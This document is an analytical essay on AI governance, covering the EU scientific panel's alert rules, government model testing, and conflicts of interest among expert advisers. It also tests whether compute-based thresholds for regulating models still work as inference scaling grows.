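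Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on qualified alerts from the panel from August 2025 until it gained its full powers a year later. But the Commission did not appoint the experts until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for about ten of those twelve months. A proposal that assumes expert advice should therefore treat it as a separate premise that the experts are in place.

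The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members (31 of 60). The AI Office can ask for more information, and must process the alert within two weeks of it being complete. It then either takes measures or closes the alert. The list of documents that the panel's secretariat must publish does not mention alerts by name, so outsiders may not learn about one that the Office has closed.

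Members can also ask for a company's unpublished information. The member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and must show that the task is impossible without the information. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may see the information.

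Together, these rules can hinder alerts. Suppose a rapporteur learns from a company's documents that it trained one of the world's best models with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's threshold. At least 28 of the 31 votes for an alert would have to come from members who had not seen the documents. The Commission also pays experts only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so they receive no pay for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, including those about models the Office has overlooked.

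The panel can more easily question the threshold as a whole through a public hearing. Any three members can ask the chair to request one, and the Commission must publish its conclusions. Participants could examine whether the models above 10²⁵ FLOP still include most of those that need examination, a question that an alert about a single model cannot settle. The panel can also advise on how the Commission classifies models, and the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists compute measurement among its members' areas of expertise.

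There is no public sign yet that the panel has done this. At its special meeting on 9 October, it discussed incidents in which humans lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's page, last updated on 5 November, mentions no qualified alert and no opinion on the compute threshold. The panel is only a few months old, and the subjects it discussed in October were arguably more urgent.

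Before the EU appointed the panel, some observers doubted that it would choose the right people. Every member state is entitled to at least one expert if a suitable candidate applies, and at least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or its partners in the European Economic Area. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, asked whether countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply a specialist in advanced AI. He complained that earlier European expert groups were full of generalists who knew the public debates better than the technology. He wanted independent evaluators who had tested advanced models themselves.

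The final list partly achieves this. It includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI. Both organisations test advanced models. Malta and Cyprus also have one member each. But most of the 60 members work in academia, so the AI Office will have to choose carefully among them when it assigns tasks.

### Government testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test AI models. Their staff can sometimes examine a model before its release, so they depend less on what developers choose to publish. CAISI conducted the American tests of DeepSeek's models mentioned earlier.

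Government testing has already influenced which models reach the public. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that before GPT-5.6's public launch on 9 July 2026, OpenAI limited the model to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities. The UK institute also tested the model before its release. The US government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concerns about their cyber capabilities.

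In both cases the government was concerned about what the models could do. The United States has therefore started to select some models for scrutiny by capability, while SB 53 and the AI Act still select them by compute. This change did not require anyone to declare the compute premise outdated. However, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) describes the restriction on Anthropic as reckless. It lasted 18 days, and officials imposed and lifted it at their own discretion, without a process set out in law. A compute threshold is a cruder test, but a developer can tell in advance whether it applies.

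It is also doubtful that the US government has enough technical staff to replace compute thresholds with tests, although most of the proposals CSET examined assume it does. In September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists brought together about 80 people from government, industry and research. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that panellists thought the government lacked the institutional capacity to respond to more autonomous AI, and that many benchmarks were poorly suited to measuring the capabilities that matter for national security. The federation's suggested policies include independent government testing and signposts based on capability, such as the ability to automate research. These are opinions from one event, which took place before the interventions of 2026.

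### Advisers inside institutes and legislatures

A governance institute can also employ a machine-learning researcher to read its drafts. This needs no legal mandate, and the adviser can correct a mistake before publication, when doing so takes little effort. The method is hard to judge from outside because successful corrections leave no public trace. If an adviser persuades a colleague to delete an outdated claim about post-training, nobody outside the institute will know it was there. Institutes could keep a log of such corrections, including those that turned out to be wrong, to show how often an adviser rejects sound premises.

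The same adviser should also be responsible for rereading old publications. Otherwise the adviser is only an in-house peer reviewer, and premises that become outdated after publication will be missed. An hour every few months would probably be enough for most proposals if each had a register entry.

Congressional technology fellowships place engineers and scientists in the offices of American legislators, usually for about a year. A fellow can question a definition while a bill is still being drafted, which a panel that meets in Geneva or Brussels cannot easily do. But the definition may not go out of date until after the fellow has left. A fellow who worked on a compute threshold could at least leave a register entry for whoever comes next.

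Congress used to have a permanent body for such work, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to study the consequences of new technologies. Its board had members from both parties. Critics complained that its long, careful studies often arrived too late to affect a vote, and Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Delay would be an even bigger problem for AI, where a two-year study could easily describe training methods that developers no longer use. The closure also shows that a standing adviser depends on continued funding, and the people who control that funding may be the ones who least like its advice.

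### How accurate the experts are

Advisers are useful only if their judgement is reasonably good, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from panels of AI experts, has some evidence on this. Its median expert forecast that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of those problems, more than twice the forecast. The comparison is not exact, because the benchmark has several sets that may differ in difficulty.

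The experts did better on time horizons, though probably not well. The median expert forecast that by the end of 2026 the best system would have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours (like METR's 50% horizon, but for success four times out of five). The best system had already reached 3.1 hours by May, with seven months left. If 80% horizons doubled every 131 days, as METR estimated for 50% horizons, the best system would have passed 3.4 hours within three weeks and reached roughly ten hours by the end of the year. This may be hard to confirm, because METR has difficulty measuring long horizons.

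People who follow AI closely made both forecasts, which look too cautious. Several participants at the Federation of American Scientists' event had a similar impression, noting that specific predictions about advanced AI had repeatedly been wrong, but that experts' estimates of when it would arrive had kept getting earlier. A panel with this bias would tend to keep premises about the pace of progress for too long.

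Two questions are far too few to justify a general correction. Both concern how fast capability rises, so they provide little evidence about whether experts can judge the relation between compute and capability. Somebody could ask a panel about that relation directly. For the example register entry, each member could estimate the probability that the signpost will be triggered before the review date. The spread of answers would be useful as well as the median. If the median is 10% but a quarter of the panel says 60%, the owner of the entry should ask that quarter for their reasons.

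A fairer test of an expert body would measure how long it takes to notice a change after it happens, because advisers don't necessarily need to forecast changes. Someone who failed to predict reasoning models in 2023 could still have recognised their importance the week o1 came out. The International AI Safety Report took about ten months after o1's release to publish an update on reasoning training. The UN panel took about two months to publish its brief on the Hugging Face attack, and the EU panel discussed loss-of-control incidents after about three months. The comparison favours the two panels, because a break-in is a public event, while the importance of a training method becomes clear only gradually.

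### Conflicts of interest

The experts who know most about how companies train AI often work for those companies, used to work for them, or receive money from their investors. The EU and the UN handle these ties differently.

During their term, members of the EU panel may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any other interest that could compromise them or appear to, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and keep the declaration up to date. The secretariat publishes the declarations. The regulation does not specifically mention shares or past employment, so these fall under the declaration requirement. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, for example, worked at OpenAI before they joined the panel. Excluding everyone who has worked for an AI provider would remove some of the people best able to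 tell when a published account of AI training is out of date.

The UN panel accepts current employees of AI companies. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, is a member, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026). She could not sit on the EU panel. An insider can spot mistakes that an academic would miss, but presumably cannot reveal her employer's unpublished methods. The panel therefore gains less information by accepting the conflict of interest than it might seem.

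UN panel members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. But when Tucker and colleagues reviewed the preliminary report in July, they found no published declarations for individual members. The panel had named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that these gaps are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assesses. Such ties make it harder for the panel to persuade people who already distrust it, but they do not show that its findings are biased, and its brief on the Hugging Face attack was harsh about how companies train agents.

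Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee that can exclude members from topics where they have a conflict. They also want governments to pay into a common fund, so that no country's money supports a particular piece of work. Their models include the European Medicines Agency, which publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members disclose their interests confidentially to a committee. Confidential disclosure may encourage members to be more thorough, but it requires outsiders to trust the committee. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* traces part of the problem to the UN panel's founding resolution, which governments kept vague because they could not agree on how the panel should work. At the IPCC, a plenary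 of all member states sets the conflict-of-interest rules.

A panel's independence from governments also matters. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which gives them a chance to weaken findings. The UN's AI panel says its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. This should make it easier for the panel to report that a premise behind a government's law no longer holds.

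Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel relies on evidence from AI developers and organisations close to them, such as benchmark scores and estimates of how fast task lengths are doubling, even though the panel warns elsewhere that developers often assess their own systems. This objection is fair for results that only the developer can check, but weaker for METR's time horizons, which outsiders can recalculate. A panel could address this objection by labelling the source of each important figure, as a register entry should.

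None of these rules covers conflicts of interest that involve reputation. Markus Anderljung, another member of the EU panel, was a lead author of the paper by 24 scholars that CSET examined for its assumptions. Having helped write such a proposal is a good qualification for reviewing it, but few people like to say that their own work is out of date. The simplest remedy is to have each premise reviewed first by someone who has not published for or against it.

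### Confidentiality and outdated expertise

An adviser who learns that a premise has failed may be barred from saying so. Members of the EU panel must not reveal confidential information they acquire through their work. In the example above, the rapporteur had seen the training figures for a model below the threshold but could not warn a researcher who was about to publish a proposal based on the compute premise.

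The panel could still publish an opinion that the 10²⁵ presumption has become unreliable, without naming the model or the company. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions unless this would disclose trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. Readers would have to take such an opinion partly on trust, so a register should treat it as a reason for an early review, like METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

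Advisers' knowledge also goes out of date. The EU regulation requires "up-to-date" expertise when the Commission selects the experts, but does not require any test of it during their term. Applications closed in September 2025 and the current term runs until about June 2028, by which time the Commission's evidence of what these experts know will be almost three years old. Someone who last trained a model before reasoning training became common might confidently give outdated advice, and a policy researcher would be unable to notice.

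Shorter terms would help, but with frequent replacement a panel would lose the members who remember why it accepted a premise. The EU keeps a reserve list of qualified candidates, which the Commission can use when it dismisses a member. The Commission could also consult people on that list when a subject comes up that no current member has worked on recently. The UN panel can consult outside experts informally and form working groups.

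Practical work is probably the best way to keep an adviser's knowledge current. The Commission can appoint members of the EU panel to evaluate models, and an expert who has recently tested a new model is much less likely to rely on knowledge of the previous generation. The Commission must first check that the evaluation would not compromise the expert's other panel work, and reassign that work if it would. However, evaluations take time, and members do this work alongside their main jobs. With 60 members and only a few evaluations a year, most of the panel would have to keep up to date another way.

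## Testing compute thresholds against inference scaling

An adviser who suspects a premise is failing can stress-test it before anyone has data on it. This involves supposing that the premise is false, working out what would happen to the rules that depend on it, and then checking the supposition against evidence. Others have already done most of this for the compute premise. In early 2025, Toby Ord supposed that developers would improve their models mainly by using more compute for inference, and worked out the consequences for governance. In August 2026, a research fellow tested part of the argument on benchmark data.

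Ord first made the argument in the Forethought essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), which he revised that October for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). In both versions, he asks whether developers would use the extra compute at deployment, to answer users, or during training, to produce long and careful answers that become data for the next model.

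### Extra inference at deployment

For deployment, the Forethought essay gives a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

In Ord's example, a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and somebody runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The extra inference is equivalent to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model should perform almost as well as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Its training compute is below the EU's and California's thresholds, but it performs like a model above both. The 0.7 comes from research that put the figure between 0.5 and 1, so the equivalent training compute could be anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

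Using 10,000 times as much inference takes little compute for anyone with only a few questions. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that generating one token takes roughly the square root of the training compute, or 10¹² FLOP for this model. If a normal answer is 1,000 tokens long, an answer with 10,000 times as much inference takes 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is a hundred-thousandth of the training compute, or about nine hours on one A100 chip at its rated speed. A company that did this for every user would match the training compute after 100,000 questions. Ord therefore thinks the threat might at first come from people who scale up inference enormously for a few important tasks.

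Regulators could also count inference compute, but Ord sees a serious problem with this because the same model could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. The threshold would therefore have to identify dangerous uses, whereas existing thresholds identify dangerous models.

Governments would also find it harder to keep track of frontier models by watching the largest data centres, because inference can run at many sites, whereas training works best in one place. In the October version, Ord adds that chip export controls and know-your-customer rules for cloud companies would probably do less to control the spread of AI.

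His view of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, changed more between the two versions. In February he expected them to become less useful and less dangerous, because their users would have to pay for all the inference. He expected stolen weights to be worth less for the same reason. In October he wrote that this would happen only "somewhat", and that someone who needs a few very good answers, for instance about chemical or biological weapons, would have more models to choose from.

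Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) are more worried in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI. They argue that inference scaling narrows the gap between open and proprietary models, so malicious users may not need to jailbreak a proprietary one. In one example, a new inference technique let Qwen3-4B, a small open model, perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. High running costs would discourage mass use of open models, as Ord says, but they would hardly affect someone with only ten questions, which is often enough for misuse.

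Running costs may not stay high. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Ord's predictions that depend on high running costs may therefore not hold for long. For example, he suggests that the first human-level systems might cost more than human workers, which would give researchers and governments time to study them.

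### Extra inference during training

Developers could instead use the extra inference to make training data. In the simpler case, a reasoning model writes large numbers of proofs and programs, the developer keeps the ones that pass a check, and the next model trains on them. This would ease the shortage of good data that, in Ord's view, may have slowed pre-training. Pre-training could then grow again, which would make training compute a fairly good guide to capability once more.

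The more worrying case is iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers repeat the process many times. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure called the network thousands of times to look further ahead. The network played better with search than alone, so DeepMind trained it to predict what the search would choose, then ran the search again with the improved network. Ord calculates that the program repeated this cycle about 1,160 times in 40 days. It ended with a rating of 5,185, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Even without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

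A language model could in principle do the same, by learning to directly give the answers it now reaches only after long reasoning. Ord lists several reasons this might fail, including that progress might stop after a few rounds or that each round might need a larger model. In October he added that nobody had yet seen a laboratory succeed with it, and that this should "give pause" about its usefulness.

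On paper, compute thresholds would cope better with inference during training than with inference at deployment. Ord counts inference during training as training compute, so the total would pass the EU's threshold. He worries that the AI Act requires oversight only once a company puts the model on the market, so a company could greatly improve its best model without outsiders knowing. Lawyers may dispute his reading of the Act. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) cites an analysis that found the Act covers systems a company uses only internally, with narrow exceptions.

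The conclusion from the deployment scenario reverses for open weights. A distilled model has the extra capability in its weights, so anyone who steals or downloads it gets the benefit without the running costs. A return to larger pre-training runs would need very large data centres, but developers could generate the training data anywhere. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning needs fewer parameter updates between devices, so it is easier to spread over several locations.

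### Effects on the industry and on testing

A month before Ord's essay, Caputo (2025) started from a similar assumption in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* and asked how it would affect the industry. The "pretraining frontier" is the highest capability developers can reach by scaling up pre-training alone. If the leading companies got stuck there, they would stop buying up scarce chips, chip prices would fall, and other companies would catch up.

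A regulator could then be overwhelmed even with a sensible threshold. Caputo doubts that the EU's AI Office could examine every general-purpose model to find those the Commission should designate for their capabilities. Caputo expects the office to rely in practice on the 10²⁵ figure and on knowing which few companies matter, and a crowded frontier would make both less useful. China might cope better because its regulators already have to track many systems for its register of algorithms.

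Caputo also considers futures in which the old rules keep working. Progress could stall, or developers could overcome the shortage of data and go back to scaling pre-training. They could also find something else to scale, such as inference or automated research, which would keep the developers with the most compute ahead. OpenAI's perplexity data may be an early sign of a return to pre-training.

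Caputo recommends more transparency, more regulatory capacity, and a search for new bottlenecks, such as specialised data. If there are too many companies to watch, regulators could watch methods instead, since there are probably fewer ways to advance the frontier than companies trying. An assumption register could likewise assign its signposts to methods. Caputo warns that regulators who create a bottleneck may end up protecting incumbents, and that governments could abuse the power to monitor AI use closely.

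Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, names three gaps in current rules. One of them, "threshold decoupling", is essentially Ord's point about deployment. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1 with less than half the training compute needed to reach the EU's threshold, so the threshold can miss a model near the frontier of its time. But R1's training compute includes reasoning training, so the example doesn't cleanly show what inference alone can do.

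Ord's February essay did not discuss "evaluation staleness". If a developer tests a model with a fixed amount of inference and users later run it with more, the test results no longer describe what the model can do. The example register entry's fallback is to select models by capability tests, which would fail in much the same way as the threshold unless testers allowed for heavy inference. By October, Ord was also recommending that tests allow for it.

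The third gap, "reasoning opacity", is that outside auditors often cannot see a model's reasoning, and the reasoning they can see does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. According to the abstract of *The Inference Gap*, these gaps apply to developers' own safety policies as well as to laws.

Caparelli Piochi thinks AI agents make every gap worse, because one task can involve hundreds of calls to a model, and says that total inference compute can far exceed training compute. The claim about total compute is true only when inference is added up across many tasks. If an agent makes 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each to a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the task uses 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP under the square-root rule, a twenty-thousandth of the training compute.

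### How far inference can replace training

These arguments depend on how much training compute inference can replace. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated this in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They studied several techniques, such as searching through possible moves in a game, or generating many answers and keeping the best. The last column of the table applies their estimates to a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

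| Type of task | Extra inference (orders of magnitude) | Training saved (orders of magnitude) | Performs like a model trained with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 1–2 | about 1 | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 2–3 | about 2 | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Tasks where checking an answer is cheap and failed attempts do no harm | 5–6 | 3–4 | 10²⁷–10²⁸ FLOP |

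Ord's example, in which a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷, is possible only in the last row, and it takes more inference there than he assumed. For other tasks, performance stops improving much earlier. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also says that the exchange works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Ord accepts that these plateaus exist but expects developers to push them back. He notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini.

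Villalobos and Atkinson observed the large savings in the last row only in programming and formal mathematics, and they have low confidence in those savings. They extrapolated over twice the range of their data, and on an easier mathematics benchmark the gains stopped. But they mention hacking as another task where checking might be easy, because an attacker can see whether an attack worked. If they are right, inference can replace the most training in one of the fields that worry regulators most.

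### The thresholds that MIRI's team proposed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that works on the dangers of superintelligence. Its Technical Governance Team has proposed a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), with three thresholds:

- Developers would need approval and oversight for training runs above 10²² FLOP.
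- Post-training above 10²³ FLOP would be illegal.
- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.

The highest threshold is slightly below the compute developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. The lowest is high enough that hobbyists would not exceed it by accident, since 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week to reach it. The proposed agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms and let its technical staff adjust the thresholds.

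Using a compute threshold as a ban requires a much stronger premise than using it as a filter. The EU's threshold is a filter, so it is useful if most of the models that need examination are above it, and the Commission can designate the others. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP is safe only if no model below it can become dangerous, however much compute is used for inference.

Lowering the threshold would not always help. According to the table, a ban would have to start at 10²³ training FLOP to keep models from matching a 10²⁴ FLOP model on most language tasks. It would have to start at 10²² for reasoning tasks and at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ for tasks whose answers are easy to check. The 16 chips would reach 10²¹ FLOP in about 17 hours, so a ban at that level would criminalize the hobbyists the team wanted to leave alone.

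The three thresholds also do not limit inference on existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained using more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them had open weights. The proposal assumes that nobody can stop people from using these models, and limits only how much they can modify them through post-training.

### The August 2026 test

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested both of Ord's scenarios with MIRI's thresholds in mind. He collected benchmark results from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and records how many tokens each one generates. Most of the analysis uses four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very difficult questions), and a test of reasoning over long texts. He took training compute figures from Epoch AI's database.

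He sorted the results into eight bands by number of tokens and averaged the ten best scores in each band. Scores rose with more tokens, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and eventually levelled off or fell. He then divided the models by training compute, in steps of half an order of magnitude from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP. Models with more training compute scored higher for any given number of tokens.

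Diminishing returns appeared in every half-year period he examined. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and could usually use more tokens before their scores peaked. The rate of improvement per token showed no consistent trend.

To estimate the exchange rate, he compared how many tokens each group of models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. He concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. But 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, and 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25. The post doesn't explain the difference.

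Both figures are within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of one to two, so the error does not overturn Ord's conclusion, but it does make thresholds look slightly more robust than his data implies. At 1.4, an order of magnitude of inference compute replaces 0.71 orders of magnitude of training compute, almost exactly Ord's 0.7. At 1.16, it replaces 0.86, so inference is a better substitute for training than Ord assumed, at least over this short range.

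The post also compares two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI estimates that the smaller model took 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train and the larger took 4.9 × 10²⁴, about nine times as much. The threshold for MIRI's proposed ban falls between these two figures. The larger model scored higher at every level of inference. It also gained 5.15 times as much from extra inference on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench.

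Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models make better use of inference on harder benchmarks. If so, on hard tasks extra inference is a poor replacement for training, although he writes at one point in his conclusion that it replaces training most effectively on those tasks.

His evidence on inference during training is weaker, as he says. Developers increasingly train models that are smaller than the size that would perform best for their training compute, and they use more data. Relative to that size, models shrink by about half every 15 months. Smaller models cost less to run, so they can generate training data more cheaply. The cost of running Artificial Analysis's main set of benchmarks at a given level of performance also fell by a median factor of 73 a year. The weighted average is a factor of 32,000 a year, or 27 without one group that o1 distorts, so the figure is very uncertain.

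Neither trend shows that anyone is running the process Ord described. Companies also want small, cheap models to serve customers at a profit, as Villalobos and Atkinson predicted in 2023.

### What the test settles

The test is good evidence against the simplest form of Ord's worry, that inference makes training compute irrelevant. On ordinary benchmarks, a model with little training compute needs many more tokens to match a larger one, and adding tokens eventually stops helping.

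Ruiloba Portilla's analysis doesn't settle whether a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would be safe, mainly because it leaves out the most dangerous case, repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and keeps those that pass a check. He measured how scores change as a model writes more tokens, and notes that this does not capture repeated sampling. Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings for that technique. His main example also covers only a 14-fold increase in inference, while Ord's argument concerns increases of 10,000 times or more. The score in his example is modest, below what o1-high had already reached.

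Most of the comparisons also mix different kinds of models. Models with more training compute may be newer and have better algorithms, which would raise their scores regardless of compute. The flattening of the curve may partly reflect weaker models that write long outputs with little benefit. The gpt-oss comparison avoids most of these problems, but according to the post's appendix, each slope comes from only two settings of one model.

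The compute figures are another weakness. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that their errors are large enough to affect his exchange rate. If the two groups of models in his example differed in training compute by a factor of 3 or 30 instead of 10, saving one order of magnitude of training compute would require 2.4 or 0.8 orders of magnitude more inference compute, respectively. This range is much wider than the gap between 1.4 and 1.16. The post's account of its method also does not mention removing the compute estimates that Epoch AI infers from benchmark scores. Including them would make the comparison partly circular.

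Ruiloba Portilla did the work as a fellow in MIRI's Technical Governance programme, so he was testing his host team's proposal. He found that its thresholds "remain a viable governance instrument". The post includes a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. He also described Ord's training scenario as a continuing challenge, an inconvenient conclusion for his hosts, and listed his scripts and data so that others can check them. Somebody without a connection to MIRI should repeat the test. They could use families of open models with published training compute and add repeated sampling on cybersecurity tasks.

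### Keeping thresholds or replacing them

Several of these writers would keep training compute as a first filter. In October, Ord softened his language from "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds to "complicating" it. He would not abandon thresholds, because models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from inference scaling and because the most capable models will probably still be among those that used the most compute. Ruiloba Portilla's results support both reasons. Ansari also considers thresholds useful for an initial selection but insufficient alone.

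Goemans and colleagues want to complement rules about models, not replace them. They consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what anyone can do with it, and concede that many impressive systems used models at or near the frontier. They answer that extra inference and better tools let more people reach dangerous capabilities, even if the most capable systems still need the best models. This argument is stronger against MIRI's ban than against the EU's filter, because a regulator can use a filter for the frontier and other measures for everything below it.

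The case for replacing training compute thresholds is that training compute measures the wrong thing. Caparelli Piochi argues that regulators should govern the amount of inference in its own right. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that users can set, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* likewise recommends including inference in any measure of performance.

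These measures work best when a company runs the model on its own servers. Nobody can enforce a reasoning budget on a model that people have downloaded, and Caparelli Piochi would ask only for disclosure in that case. Cloud companies could look for unusual amounts of inference, but the nine hours on one chip in the earlier example certainly would not stand out, and Goemans and colleagues are unsure that misuse would stand out at all.

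Ansari reviews 20 alternatives for governing inference. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, though Ansari says this does not make them complete governance tools. None is adequate against a well-equipped state that runs the model itself.

The compute threshold should therefore stay as a filter for now, and regulators should assess the models it selects with plenty of inference compute. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to take inference compute into account. To cover capable models that fall below the threshold, he suggests a rule that applies to every model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and to models above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, if their post-training lets them use a lot of inference.

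The lower threshold for models with reasoning training would cover DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b but not gpt-oss-20b. Ord worries that it would make the rule more complicated and less clear. It might also make the rule much broader, because reasoning training is now so common that the lower threshold could apply to most new general-purpose models. A regulator without the staff to examine them all could require only a capability test at a high inference budget for models that meet just the lower threshold, and keep the heavier duties for those that score well.

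## Scenarios and exercises covering several routes to advanced AI

AI development could depart from a proposal's assumptions in several ways. Developers might use inference more heavily, spread training over many sites, find far more efficient algorithms, or replace language models with something else. Nobody has data yet on some of these changes, but an analyst can suppose that each has happened and ask which of the proposal's premises would then be false.

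This doesn't require predicting which change will come. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends scenario planning to governance researchers because neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods yields reliable predictions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare scenario planning with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think one unlikely. Language models drafted most of that RAND report under the direction of human researchers, who checked and revised the text.

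### Routes that would break current rules

If a developer trained one model across many data centres, the total number of operations would still count towards a compute threshold, but the premise that outsiders can check the total would fail. Suppose a developer splits a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP equally between 40 cloud companies. Each company sees only 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's threshold, and has no reason to report anything. Rules for companies would also work poorly if no single company ran the project. Goemans and colleagues list decentralised development among the cases that such rules handle badly, because responsibility is fragmented.

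If algorithmic efficiency improved greatly, the compute total would still be easy to check, but it would be misleading. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) put the usual improvement at about threefold a year and cite an estimate of sixfold for modern models. A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ after about two years at the first rate and after 15 or 16 months at the second. These gains have mostly come from many small improvements, so there is little data on sudden large ones. An analyst can treat a sudden gain as ordinary progress arriving early. A hundredfold gain, for example, equals about four years of progress at the threefold rate.

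Such gains would also undermine the premise that only a few rich companies matter. Genewein and colleagues calculate that, even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

Other gains come from outside the model. Goemans and colleagues call the improvement that developers and users get from tools, elaborate prompts or teams of agents "systems gain". Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Anyone can copy such a system once its design is public. "Asset gain" comes from resources the model's developer lacks, such as classified data or military hardware.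 In research that Goemans and colleagues cite, specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute. With such data, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP could therefore do some tasks as well as one trained with 10²⁶.

The scenarios also cover continual learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing after release. Rules that require a test before release depend on the parameters staying fixed afterward, which is mostly true of today's models. If a model learned from its users, a test in January might be a poor guide to its behavior in June.

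Developers could also move away from large language models. According to AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), RAND's report *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* recommended a portfolio of alternatives, from neural networks with built-in physics to brain-inspired computing. Sarma and colleagues describe Turing Award winner Yann LeCun's proposal for systems that learn abstract representations of the world by observing it instead of predicting the next token. A regulator could probably still count the operations used to train such a system, but would have to work out from scratch what the count implied about capability. Counting floating-point operations could fail for brain-inspired chips, which may compute largely without them.

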